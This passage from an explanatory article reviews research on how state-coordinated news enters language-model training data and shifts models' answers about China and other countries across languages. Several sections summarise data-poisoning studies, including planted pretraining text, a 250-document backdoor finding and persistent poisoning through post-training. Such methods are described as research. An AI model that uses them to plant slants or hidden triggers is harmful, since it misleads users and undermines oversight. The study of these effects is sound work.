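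They suggest that the models reproduce state phrases more often because the state repeats them so much, but in their own sample the typical ordinary opening occurred 3,469 times and the typical state opening only 89 times. If the companies' corpora resembled CulturaX, repetition should have favoured the ordinary phrases. Perhaps it did not because the companies filter out disclaimers and similar boilerplate before training, but nobody outside the companies can check.

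In a second test, with longer passages, Waight and colleagues took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They picked three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half to complete. The five models succeeded 50 times in total, and 26 of those successes came from Claude 3 Opus. This is a tiny fraction of the attempts, but the researchers wanted only to show that at least some whole articles were in the training text.

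Some of the 50 are weaker evidence than others. Eight are messages of condolence from Xi after a plane fire in Moscow or the explosion in Beirut. Such messages are worded almost identically after every disaster, so a model could have learned the wording without seeing that particular article. A report on a 2015 interest-rate cut is stronger evidence. Three models continued it in nearly the original words and gave the correct figures for lending and deposit rates, none of which were in the part they received.

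The two tests together make it very likely that these models learned from text containing state-coordinated news, though not necessarily from state websites, since so many other sites copy it. The tests can't measure how much of it there was. The phrases in the main test were chosen because they were the most likely to be memorised, so a memorisation rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the corpus was state media. A model could also fail the test despite having trained on the text, since models can recite very little of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an older open model, can recite about 1% of its training data.

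Waight and colleagues ran the main test in January 2025 on models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They have since published a replication with newer models on the project's website.

### State outlets in the English crawls

Li and colleagues started from the websites of outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media around the world by funding, ownership and editorial control. They reduced its seven categories to two, "controlled" and "independent". They used a language model to suggest web addresses for the outlets and checked them by hand, which left 1,183. They then extracted every page from these sites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training corpora that also come from Common Crawl. After dropping the countries and languages with the fewest pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

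Many of these articles are repeats. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. Keeping one copy of each page leaves 58 million articles in total and cuts the English part from 79 million to 21 million. Training a model on all of FineWeb would therefore include the average English state-media article almost four times.

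Among the English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole stayed well below 1% of English pages throughout. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's approximate share of all English pages:

| Crawl | All state media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
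| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of English text was only slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half their 2017 share. The rise to 93% happened mostly because independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, nearly disappeared from the text.

Li and colleagues describe two shifts. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second shift to publishers blocking web crawlers. The controlled share rose from about 70% at the end of 2023 to 81% in early 2024 and above 90% by spring 2025.

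The explanation is plausible, but it rests on page counts, not on a check of which sites blocked crawlers and when. Such blocking would also add to the effect of the paywalls and lawsuits described earlier. When a publisher blocks crawlers to protect its articles, free state-media accounts of the same events stay in the corpus.

### Which outlets count as controlled

Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. That year, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, and this change has a large effect. Articles that Voice of America published in 2014 count as controlled, although the database rated the agency independent as late as 2024. The United States has the most English pages of any country, 15.7 million, and 58.3% of them, about 9.2 million, now count as controlled, more than the 8.26 million from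 Russia.

With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, a similar trend that ends 11 points below the 93% figure. The controlled group also includes Qatar's Al Jazeera and all the state-media pages from Singapore and South Africa. So 93% is higher than the share held by governments like China's or Russia's, and a "controlled" page isn't necessarily slanted.

The balance between countries' state media can be much more uneven on a particular dispute than in the overall figures. The English crawls contain about 50 times as many pages from Russian state media as from Ukrainian. Li and colleagues had a language model extract factual statements from a set of these articles and group them by subject. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most of the ten English subjects concerning Crimea. They wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets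 wrote that Russia had annexed it. The numbers were far more even in the two countries' own languages. A model also learns about Crimea from a great deal of English text that no state published.

### Languages with little other text

In languages with little text online, a few outlets can make up a large part of the corpus. These figures are from FineWeb-2:

| Language | Pages in the corpus | From state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
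|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media accounts for about 30,000 pages of Uyghur text, more than a sixth of all the Uyghur pages available. The same number would be a tiny share of the Chinese pages. Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, also has a high share of state media, but all of those pages come from independent outlets, so a high share does not necessarily mean government control.

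The "controlled" label also does not show which government controls an outlet. Radio Free Asia, which long ran a Uyghur service, belongs to the American agency that State Media Monitor reclassified in 2025. The Uyghur pages labeled "controlled" may therefore include American-funded reporting on China as well as Chinese state news. Many of the other state-media pages in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian come from outlets that have no rating.

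### Why Chinese scores 0.2% on one count and 1.64% on the other

The share of Chinese pages that matched in CulturaX was about eight times the very small share for Chinese state media in the last table. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two corpora differ in their sources, dates and filters, but most of the gap probably arises because the studies counted different things.

Li and colleagues counted a page only if a state outlet hosted it. This leaves out government websites, news portals that carry scripts, and the company and fiction sites where Waight and colleagues found official wording. In CulturaX, only 12.2% of the matches were on known government or news sites. Counting those alone lowers the share of the corpus from 1.64% to 0.2%, the same as Li and colleagues' figure. The exact agreement is a coincidence, since the two lists of websites differ, but the drop shows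 how much a count by website can miss.

The 0.2% represents roughly 1.3 million Chinese-language pages, but outlets from China supplied only 419,000 pages in all languages other than English. Most of the 1.3 million must therefore come from state media based elsewhere, and about a quarter are from independent outlets. The list of addresses may also have missed some Chinese pages, since its entry for Xinhua points to the agency's English section.

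Copying could raise the figures for other languages too. If Belarusian or Turkmen sites reuse official wording as freely as Chinese ones do, the state's share of the text is well above 8%. The increase may be smaller if those languages have few other sites to do the copying. A count by website can't measure this, and Li and colleagues did not search for copied text.

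## Training a model further on scripted news

The training data of commercial models very likely includes state-coordinated text, but that alone doesn't show that the text changes the models' answers about China. Ideally, a researcher would train a large model twice, with the state's text and without it, and compare the answers. But commercial developers keep their training procedures secret, and training many large models from scratch is too expensive. Waight and colleagues instead continued pretraining an existing model on Chinese news.

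The researchers chose Llama 2 13b, an open model from the American company Meta. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and fits on one high-end chip. Its pretraining data contained very little Chinese text, and so probably almost no state-coordinated news.

### Three sets of Chinese text

Any Chinese text might change how a model describes China. To separate the effect of scripting from the effect of reading more Chinese, the researchers trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of documents:

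- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that the central government had probably written, identified by the method described in the last section.
- **Unscripted news:** other articles from the same 46 newspapers, which the state controls but had not scripted. Each one matched a scripted article in topic, year and length.
- **General web text:** Chinese pages from CulturaX of similar length. The researchers first removed any page whose similarity to a state-coordinated article was above 0.1, half the threshold they had used to count matches.

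The comparison between the two sets of news is the most informative, because both come from mainland newspapers. The researchers matched 41,517 scripted articles with articles from the other set and dropped 6,034 that had no match. The topics were broad, such as "business and finance" or "local politics", so two matched articles could cover quite different events. The difference between the sets may therefore come partly from what the government chooses to script and partly from how it words the scripts.

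The researchers trained the model for 1,000 steps and saved a snapshot of it every 100 steps. Each step used 64 examples of up to 512 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That makes 64,000 examples, more than the number of articles, so some articles must have supplied more than one.

The researchers trained every snapshot and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions with example answers, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions. They then asked each model, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, such as whether its courts are corrupt or whether Mao Zedong was a great leader. GPT-4o, the model judge, compared each snapshot's answer with the original model's answer to the same question and picked the one more favourable to China.

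### Almost 80% at the first snapshot

At the first measurement, after 6,400 scripted examples (at most 3.3 million tokens), the further trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. A figure of 50% would have meant no difference from the original model, according to the project's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*.

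All three sets made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, and unscripted news on similar topics had a smaller one. With 144 questions, the margin of error on a result of 80% is about 7 percentage points either way. This margin accounts for variation from the choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs.

The rise after training on general web text is a reason for caution in any study that compares languages. Removing near-copies of state articles does not remove the effects of self-censorship, and people writing in Chinese may be warmer about China than people writing in English. Only the effect of the scripted articles beyond that of general web text is good evidence about scripting.

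The researchers also asked the model about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its answers about these countries changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more positive about governments in general.

Waight and colleagues print the models' answers to three of the questions, and the table summarises the answers to two of those questions. The models in the last three rows had been trained on all 64,000 examples.

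| Further pretraining | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a hybrid system | Yes, but many rules are unfair and the government may influence results |
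| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

On autocracy, the answers become more favourable in the order the overall results suggest. The answers on elections do not fully follow that order. The model trained on general web text is more positive than the one trained on unscripted news, partly because it describes a one-party state as having multi-party elections. Factual errors can also make an answer more favourable, which is one reason to rely on the full set of questions rather than on a striking example.

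### How often, and by how much

The 80% is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer was more favourable. It does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. If the original model calls 100 institutions "mostly fair" and the trained model calls them all "fair", the trained model's win rate is 100%, although the answers differ only slightly. If instead 20 answers turn from condemnation into praise and the other 80 stay the same, the judge splits those 80 evenly and the win rate is only 60%.

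To check this, Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately for whether it reflected positively on China. Training on scripted news raised the share of positive answers more than training on either of the other sets did, so the high win rate didn't come only from slight differences in tone. But this check also counts answers, so it doesn't measure how strong the praise was.

An earlier experiment measured how far models' political positions moved after further training. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing American text, taken either from news sites or from Reddit. They then scored the models' agreement with 62 political statements on a social scale and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

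The models generally moved towards the politics of the text. The largest highlighted shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were small, however. News moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, and Reddit by 1.60. Training on more text and for more passes did not push the model to either extreme.

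The small shifts are compatible with a win rate of 80%, because the trained model will win most comparisons if training moves most answers slightly in the same direction. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text about Chinese politics, so it was probably easier to shift on that subject in Chinese than RoBERTa was on American politics in English.

Feng and colleagues also built misinformation detectors from their models. Detectors based on left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media, and those based on right-leaning models did the reverse. This resembles the result for the headline classifiers built on the two encyclopedias.

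### Spillover into other languages

Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions about China in other languages. The scripts were in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but the training also made answers more favourable in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The effects in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese were smaller.

Their explanation is that these languages share tokens with simplified Chinese. A model stores what it learns about a token in the same parameters whichever language the token appears in. Many characters are identical in simplified and traditional Chinese, and Japanese uses many Chinese characters too. When training changes how the model continues a phrase containing one of them, the change can carry over to other languages that use the character. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed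 by Japanese and then Korean, and the sizes of the effects follow the same order.

Vietnamese fits this explanation well. It has borrowed many words from Chinese but writes them in the Latin alphabet, so the two languages share few tokens. But the comparison covers only six languages, and they differ in other ways, including how well Llama 2 handles them. Shared tokens also can't be the whole explanation, because the training made answers in English somewhat more favourable too. Some of the influence must pass through what the model has learned about meaning.

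The result for traditional Chinese matters most in Taiwan, where people write in those characters. If commercial models behave the same way, news scripted for mainland readers could affect the answers Taiwanese users receive.

### How much text is needed

None of the three training sets mixed scripted news with other text, whereas in a real corpus state-coordinated wording appears among a much larger number of other pages. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested how much the mixture matters by further pretraining models on text with different shares of false factual statements. Models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases when a tenth of the text was false and in 27–33% when half was. A model's answer tended to stay the same for a long stretch of training and then switch within a short one. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after roughly 100,000 tokens.

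By that standard, a state would need to supply a large share of the text to have much effect. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that much smaller amounts can be enough when models learn from scratch. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then tested on new questions whether each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that company. Without the planted text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

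| Planted share of pretraining text | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

A share of 0.001% of training tokens, or one in 100,000, was enough for a clear effect before instruction training, and going from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing. Even the smallest share involved a lot of repetition. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is roughly half a million. These all came from 40 questions and answers, so each must have appeared a few hundred times.

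The two experiments probably produced different results because the training data already contained more text on one subject than on the other. A model that has learned a fact from many sources needs a lot of contrary text before its answer changes. Few web pages compare Citroen and Renault on rough roads, so a few hundred repetitions of a claim can determine the model's answer. Chinese politics falls between these two cases. The web contains plenty of criticism of Xi Jinping, but much less of it is in Chinese, and the state may have written nearly all the text about an obscure official institution.

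Graf and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Souly and others in which 250 documents, whatever the size of the model or corpus, were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. That number is a poor guide to the influence of state media, because a trigger can be a phrase that nobody else uses, whereas a government has to compete with everyone else who writes about it.

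### From Llama 2 to commercial models

The most serious objection to the Llama experiment is that the Chinese text came last in training. Later examples can overwrite what a model learned from earlier ones, and models reproduce phrases from late in training more often than earlier phrases. Waight and colleagues raise this problem. They describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models.

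*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much the order matters. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included documents in which AI systems behave well in dangerous situations. These documents made up about 1% of the text. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. This suggests that a small amount of text has an unusually large effect when it comes late, and therefore that the Llama experiment overstates what the same amount would do if scattered through a corpus.

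Text can also have an effect when it is added earlier in training. Graf and colleagues mixed their text into the whole of pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, placing invented conversations, which made up 0.1% of the text, at random points in the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Some conversations favoured one product over another, and some contained false facts, such as California being larger than Texas. The models' preferences shifted accordingly, and a measurable shift remained after two stages of post-training.

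A second objection concerns the training method. To save computing, Waight and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additions to them, a technique called LoRA. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A a short, wide one. The width of B is called the rank. If W measures 5,000 by 5,000, it contains 25 million numbers, while at the rank of 32 used in the experiment B and A together contain 320,000, or 1.3% as many. Ordinary pretraining adjusts all of W.

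The researchers repeated the experiment with a rank of 8, which cuts the additions to a quarter of that size, and the results were largely the same. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on exactly how many numbers the training can change, though they did not test full training. They also repeated it with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. Scripted news again made answers about China more favourable, and the effect again spilled over into other languages, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of Llama 2. But they kept the same settings, so the replication has the original's other weaknesses, including the order of the text.

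### What post-training leaves behind

The experiment used very little instruction training. Commercial developers use far more, and in many languages. When Waight and colleagues translated their 6,706 instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect on Chinese answers.

An experiment on compassion for animals suggests why the language matters. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) also used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents linking AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on about 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

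The Llama 2 model had received a similar amount of further pretraining by its first snapshot, and it was then trained on more instruction examples, yet it kept its slant. One difference is that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used English for both the documents and the instructions, while Waight and colleagues taught the slant in Chinese and used mostly English instructions. Perhaps the English instructions left intact much of what the model had learned in Chinese. The weaker effect after Chinese instructions fits this explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

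The results of Graf and colleagues also suggest that a slant may not survive instruction training. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, this training reduced a shift of about 19 points to about 3, and in their tests larger models generally kept less of the shift than smaller ones. When they removed the labels that marked the planted text as questions and answers, the shift was almost as large before instruction training (18.2 points), but none of it remained afterwards. News articles are more like the unlabelled text than like a conversation with a chatbot.

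Tice and colleagues found much more persistence. Their models were larger and went through much fuller post-training, with more than 2 million conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained on the documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option in 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for models that were not. The added text, about 5.5 billion tokens, was also far more than the other experiments used.

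Documents about badly behaved AI had a less lasting effect. They raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after it, these models made fewer harmful choices than models trained without the documents. Adding such documents in other ways did cause a lasting increase. A slant may survive more easily when post-training reinforces it or doesn't address the subject. In safety training, developers have much more reason to correct a model that favours deception than one that describes Chinese local elections too favourably.

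## Asking the same question in two languages

In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news changed the model's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should also describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Outsiders can check this without seeing the training data by asking each question in both languages.

Waight and colleagues asked the same questions in two languages in three audits, which are systematic tests of a finished product. The first used their own questions about China and five other countries, the second used questions from real users, and the third compared 37 countries.

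### Hiding the language from the judge

A judge who can see that an answer is in Chinese may expect it to favour China. Waight and colleagues therefore put both answers into the same language before anyone compared them:

1. They asked a model the same question in Chinese and in English.
2. They translated each answer into the other language. This gave them one pair of answers in English and one in Chinese, each made up of an original and a translation.
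3. A judge read a pair without knowing which answer came from which question, and picked the more favourable one.
4. They calculated how often the answer to the Chinese question won, with 50% again meaning no difference.

Model judges compared the two answers in both English and Chinese, while human judges saw them in one of the two languages, chosen at random. Using both languages helps cancel out any bias against translations, which often read a little stiffly. Suppose the Chinese-prompted answer would win 75% of the time without this bias, and the bias shifts the result by 10 points. The answer would then win 65% of the English pairs, where it is the translation, and 85% of the Chinese pairs, where it is the original, which still averages 75%.

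### Answers about China

In the human test, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries. All were fluent in Chinese and had either studied Chinese politics or grown up in China. They had no written definition of "favourable" and guessed when unsure. Waight and colleagues registered the design in advance, so they could not choose the questions after seeing the results.

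The assistants picked the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for the others. The lower figure is close to chance, but on some of these other questions most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer, and on others most preferred the English-prompted one. These questions covered Russia and North Korea as well as the United States and its allies, which may explain the split. So the control shows that asking in Chinese doesn't make answers more flattering to every government, but the language may still matter for countries other than China.

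Waight and colleagues then used model judges to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. GPT-4o judged the two GPT models, and Claude Opus judged the two Claude models. The table gives the results for China.

| Model (2024 versions) | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The result for GPT-3.5 is close to the human result, although the questions differed slightly. Waight and colleagues note that the larger model from each company showed the larger difference. There are only two such comparisons, and the models in each differ in more than size.

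For the United Kingdom and the United States, the judges had no clear preference, but for Russia and North Korea they picked the Chinese-prompted answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time. Chinese state media tend to defend other authoritarian governments, so their influence would produce roughly this pattern.

### Questions from real users

Few people ask a chatbot directly whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, as the researchers did. To find more typical questions, Waight and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT. They estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. Of the 98 such requests they found in a random sample, 46 asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work, and 29 asked for information or an opinion.

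They took 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, translated them into English and repeated the comparison. They did the same with 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models answered more favourably in Chinese on both sets.

WildChat's users are not typical, since they chose to take part and some wrote many of the prompts. The two websites have a different set of users, but those users were writing to other people, not to a chatbot. The requests for essays probably make the difference between the two languages look smaller than it is for ordinary questions, since a student who asks for an essay praising Party policy will get praise in either language.

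### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the difference, it should appear in other countries too, and be larger where control is stricter. But Spanish text, for example, comes from many countries with very different media, so answers in Spanish can't be linked to one government. Waight and colleagues therefore included a country only if at least 70% of its main language's speakers live there.

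They also required that the language appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o handle it reliably. To test GPT-4o's reliability, they had it translate 108 questions into each language and back, then measured how close the results were in meaning to the originals. These rules left 37 countries, which they grouped by their scores in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

| Press freedom | Countries | Examples |
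|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | Norway, Estonia, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 5 | Italy, Czechia, Iceland |
| Problematic | 16 | Japan, Hungary, Brazil |
| Difficult | 4 | Indonesia, Thailand, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | 6 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

The researchers asked 4,941 questions about these countries, or roughly 134 per country. They asked each question in English and in the country's own language, and compared the answers as before. Another 1,110 questions about the United States and China served as controls.

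The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about it were in its own language compared with the other language. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the country's own language. Waight and colleagues connect this with research showing that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative news.

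The pattern was clear for questions about countries and their institutions, but much weaker for questions about leaders. Claude's answers about leaders stayed near 50%, which Waight and colleagues attribute to its tendency to avoid judging political figures. The choice of leaders may also have mattered, because two of the four for most countries were opposition figures, whom a controlled press has little reason to praise.

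Only ten of the 37 countries are in the two least free groups, and four of those (Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) have closely related languages. Because training in one language can affect answers in another, these four are not fully independent evidence.

### Newer models

Waight and colleagues ran the original audits between November 2023 and February 2025. In *Model Audit* and *Cross-National Audit*, two pages on the project's website, they repeat them with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine still answered more favourably about China in Chinese. Messing, the co-author who built the website, writes that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese than older ones.

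Messing also reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability in a country's own language, across 38 countries (presumably the original 37 and China). A linear fit on press freedom alone would therefore account for about 79% of the variation between countries. The correlation measures how closely the differences follow press freedom, not how large they are.

In the original audits, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The repeat leaves out any question that the model refused in either language. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the six-country audit and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the larger one. The remaining questions are probably less sensitive on average, so the results for these two models may not apply to the topics they avoid.

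Both versions tested what the models had learned, but many chatbots now also search the web before they answer. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an August 2026 audit carried out with the Persian fact-checking project Factnameh, put questions about Iran to seven models with web search switched on, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model scored each answer from 1 (in line with the Iranian state's account) to 3 (challenging it).

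Only 7.6% of the answers followed the state's account. When all seven models used the same search engine, their average scores were nearly identical, between 2.42 and 2.50. In those answers, almost a third of the citations were to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian, and fewer than 16% were to Iranian state or licensed media. Search results like these could offset a slant a model learned from its corpus.

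Gemini's own search ran for 54% of the English questions but only 21% of the same questions in Persian. When a chatbot has web access, its answers may therefore differ between two languages because it searched the web in one and relied on its training in the other.

### National pride and foreign criticism

People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whoever controls the press. The audits of China can't rule this out. But pride alone should make Norwegian answers favour Norway and Turkmen answers favour Turkmenistan, and the models showed little or no such preference in the freest countries. Pride could still be stronger where the press is less free, though state media might be part of the reason.

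Turkmen and Tajik also have little text online, and a model may give bland, polite answers in a language it knows poorly. If so, its answers in these languages should be more favourable to every country. But answers to the control questions about the United States and China generally showed no such link with press freedom. The partial exception was that answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. This may be because the press in those countries is friendlier to China, but with only 30 control questions per language, it is hard to be sure.

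The measure is also a comparison with English, so it rises if the English answers are unusually harsh. English-language newspapers probably criticise the government of Turkmenistan more than that of Norway. Waight and colleagues tested for this by replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese, using 30% of the questions. The pattern held for every model in both comparisons, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese.

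The Chinese comparison is the harder test of the two. Journalists writing in Spanish may be as critical of Turkmenistan as those writing in English, but Chinese state media are more likely to defend Turkmenistan's government. Waight and colleagues expected this to hide some of the difference, but three of the four models still showed the pattern.

Press freedom also correlates with wealth, democracy and geography, and 37 countries are too few to separate all of these. The researchers got similar results with most of the five alternative measures from V-Dem, a database on democracy. The link was weaker for the measure of a government's technical ability to censor the internet. They expected this, because a country such as Haiti can have a constrained press without the means to block websites. But the measures overlap heavily, so these results can't separate the effect of media control from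 that of other features of authoritarian rule.

### Translation and the judges

Showing each pair in both languages protects against a judge who prefers original text, but not against differences in how the questions are worded. A Chinese word for "autocracy" may sound harsher or milder than the English one, and models are sensitive to such differences. When Gazzetta asked about the same topics in the Iranian state's vocabulary and in the opposition's, the average scores differed by 0.67 to 1.08 points for models using their own search. Those questions were deliberately slanted, so an ordinary translation should matter much less. Translation could explain the results for 37 countries only if the wording also became more flattering as press freedom declined, which seems unlikely.

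GPT-4o translated all the questions and answers in the 37-country audit and judged the answers from the GPT models, so any slant of its own could have affected both steps. The 2026 repeat for China used Google Translate and a panel of six judges from different developers, and the difference remained. In the original audit, Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the Claude answers and got very similar results. Claude's own judgements were more sensitive to how the answers were presented. The pattern across countries was somewhat weaker when Claude read the pairs in the local language than in English.

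They also corrected the model judges' verdicts on the six-country audit against human ones. Three research assistants labelled a random sample of pairs, and the majority's choice counted as correct. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

In a made-up example, a model judge picks the Chinese-prompted answer in 80% of all pairs. In the sample that humans also judged, it picks that answer 82% of the time and the humans 78%, so the corrected rate is 76%. In the real data the correction changed little, so errors by the model judges probably don't explain the results.

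Chance can't explain them either. In Gazzetta's audit, between 4% and 21% of questions got a different score when the researchers asked them again. But this randomness affects both languages, so in a paired comparison it pushes the result towards 50%.

### Guessing who is asking

A model may treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's nationality and adjust its answer to what that user would probably want to hear. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models adapt in this way to a user's political leanings. This explanation is hard to rule out for the 37 countries, because the 70% rule selects the languages that reveal most about where a user lives.

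Some of the results don't fit the explanation that the model flatters readers about their own country. If it did, it should flatter Norwegians too, and it would have no obvious reason to praise North Korea to a Chinese reader. Flattery could explain both findings only if the model guessed at the reader's politics as well as their nationality, perhaps by assuming that people in less free countries support their governments. If it learned that assumption from government-controlled text, the corpus would still be responsible, though less directly.

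A separate audit of medical advice provides an indirect test. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in 56 languages, at what age children should have particular vaccines. A model that inferred where the reader lived would do best to give that country's official schedule, but the models mostly gave the American one. Even for doses where the two schedules differed, they gave the American age between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time.

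GPT-4o was more likely to give the local age when most of a language's speakers lived in one country. Where the schedules differed, it gave the local age for an estimated 16.8% of doses if 98% of speakers lived in one country, and for 8% if 60% did. Waight and colleagues attribute this to the text that health ministries publish. The model could also produce this result by guessing the reader's nationality, which is easier when nearly all of a language's speakers live in one place. Either way, the effect is small. These models seldom adjusted a fact to the reader's likely country even when it would have helped, although they might still have adjusted their tone.

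A more direct test would keep the question in English and change only the user's stated nationality. If "I am from China" produced the same shift as asking in Chinese, guessing about the user would be the better explanation.

### Refusals and uneven post-training

Developers can also create a difference between languages after pretraining. In *The silence of the LLMs* (2025), Urman and Makhortykh compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) answered questions about politicians and political issues in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They found significant differences in how the chatbots withheld political information or made false claims about it. The paper's full title links the bias to guardrails, the restrictions a developer adds to stop a model from answering certain questions.

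Companies train on much of the same web text, so when one chatbot withholds information that another provides, guardrails are a more likely cause than the corpus. A developer might block questions about a war or an election in the languages of the countries involved. A Russian speaker would then get less information from the chatbot than an English speaker, even if the model had not been trained on any Russian state media.

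A favourability score can misrepresent this kind of difference. Suppose a model gives equally favourable answers in two languages, but refuses 20 out of 100 questions in English only. The judge splits the other 80 comparisons evenly and counts each refusal as a loss for English. The other language then wins 40 + 20 = 60% of the comparisons, although no answer is slanted. If the model instead refuses 20 questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian only, Russian wins 40%. The model then appears less favourable to Putin in Russian, when it is actually keeping criticism of him from Russian readers.

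The 2026 repeat removed this problem by leaving out refusals, and the difference between Chinese and English remained for all nine models, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. But post-training also affects the answers models give when they don't refuse, and leaving out refusals does not control for that.

The same referee thought the main finding unsurprising, since models are known to reflect their training text. Waight and colleagues replied that the finding was not obvious in advance. Models use many of the same parameters for every language, and researchers have found that post-training against toxic language in one language carries over to others. American developers are also unlikely to train their models to support authoritarian governments. These factors should all reduce a difference that came from the corpus.

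But the carry-over may be incomplete. Scripted news had a weaker effect on Llama 2's Chinese answers when the later instructions were in Chinese too. If commercial developers do most of their post-training in English, they may correct a slant in English and leave more of it in other languages. The slant would come from the corpus, but the gap between the two languages would come partly from post-training. This explanation would also fit the results for the 37 countries, but an audit of the finished models can't measure how much each stage contributed.

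### DeepSeek-R1 in two Chinese scripts

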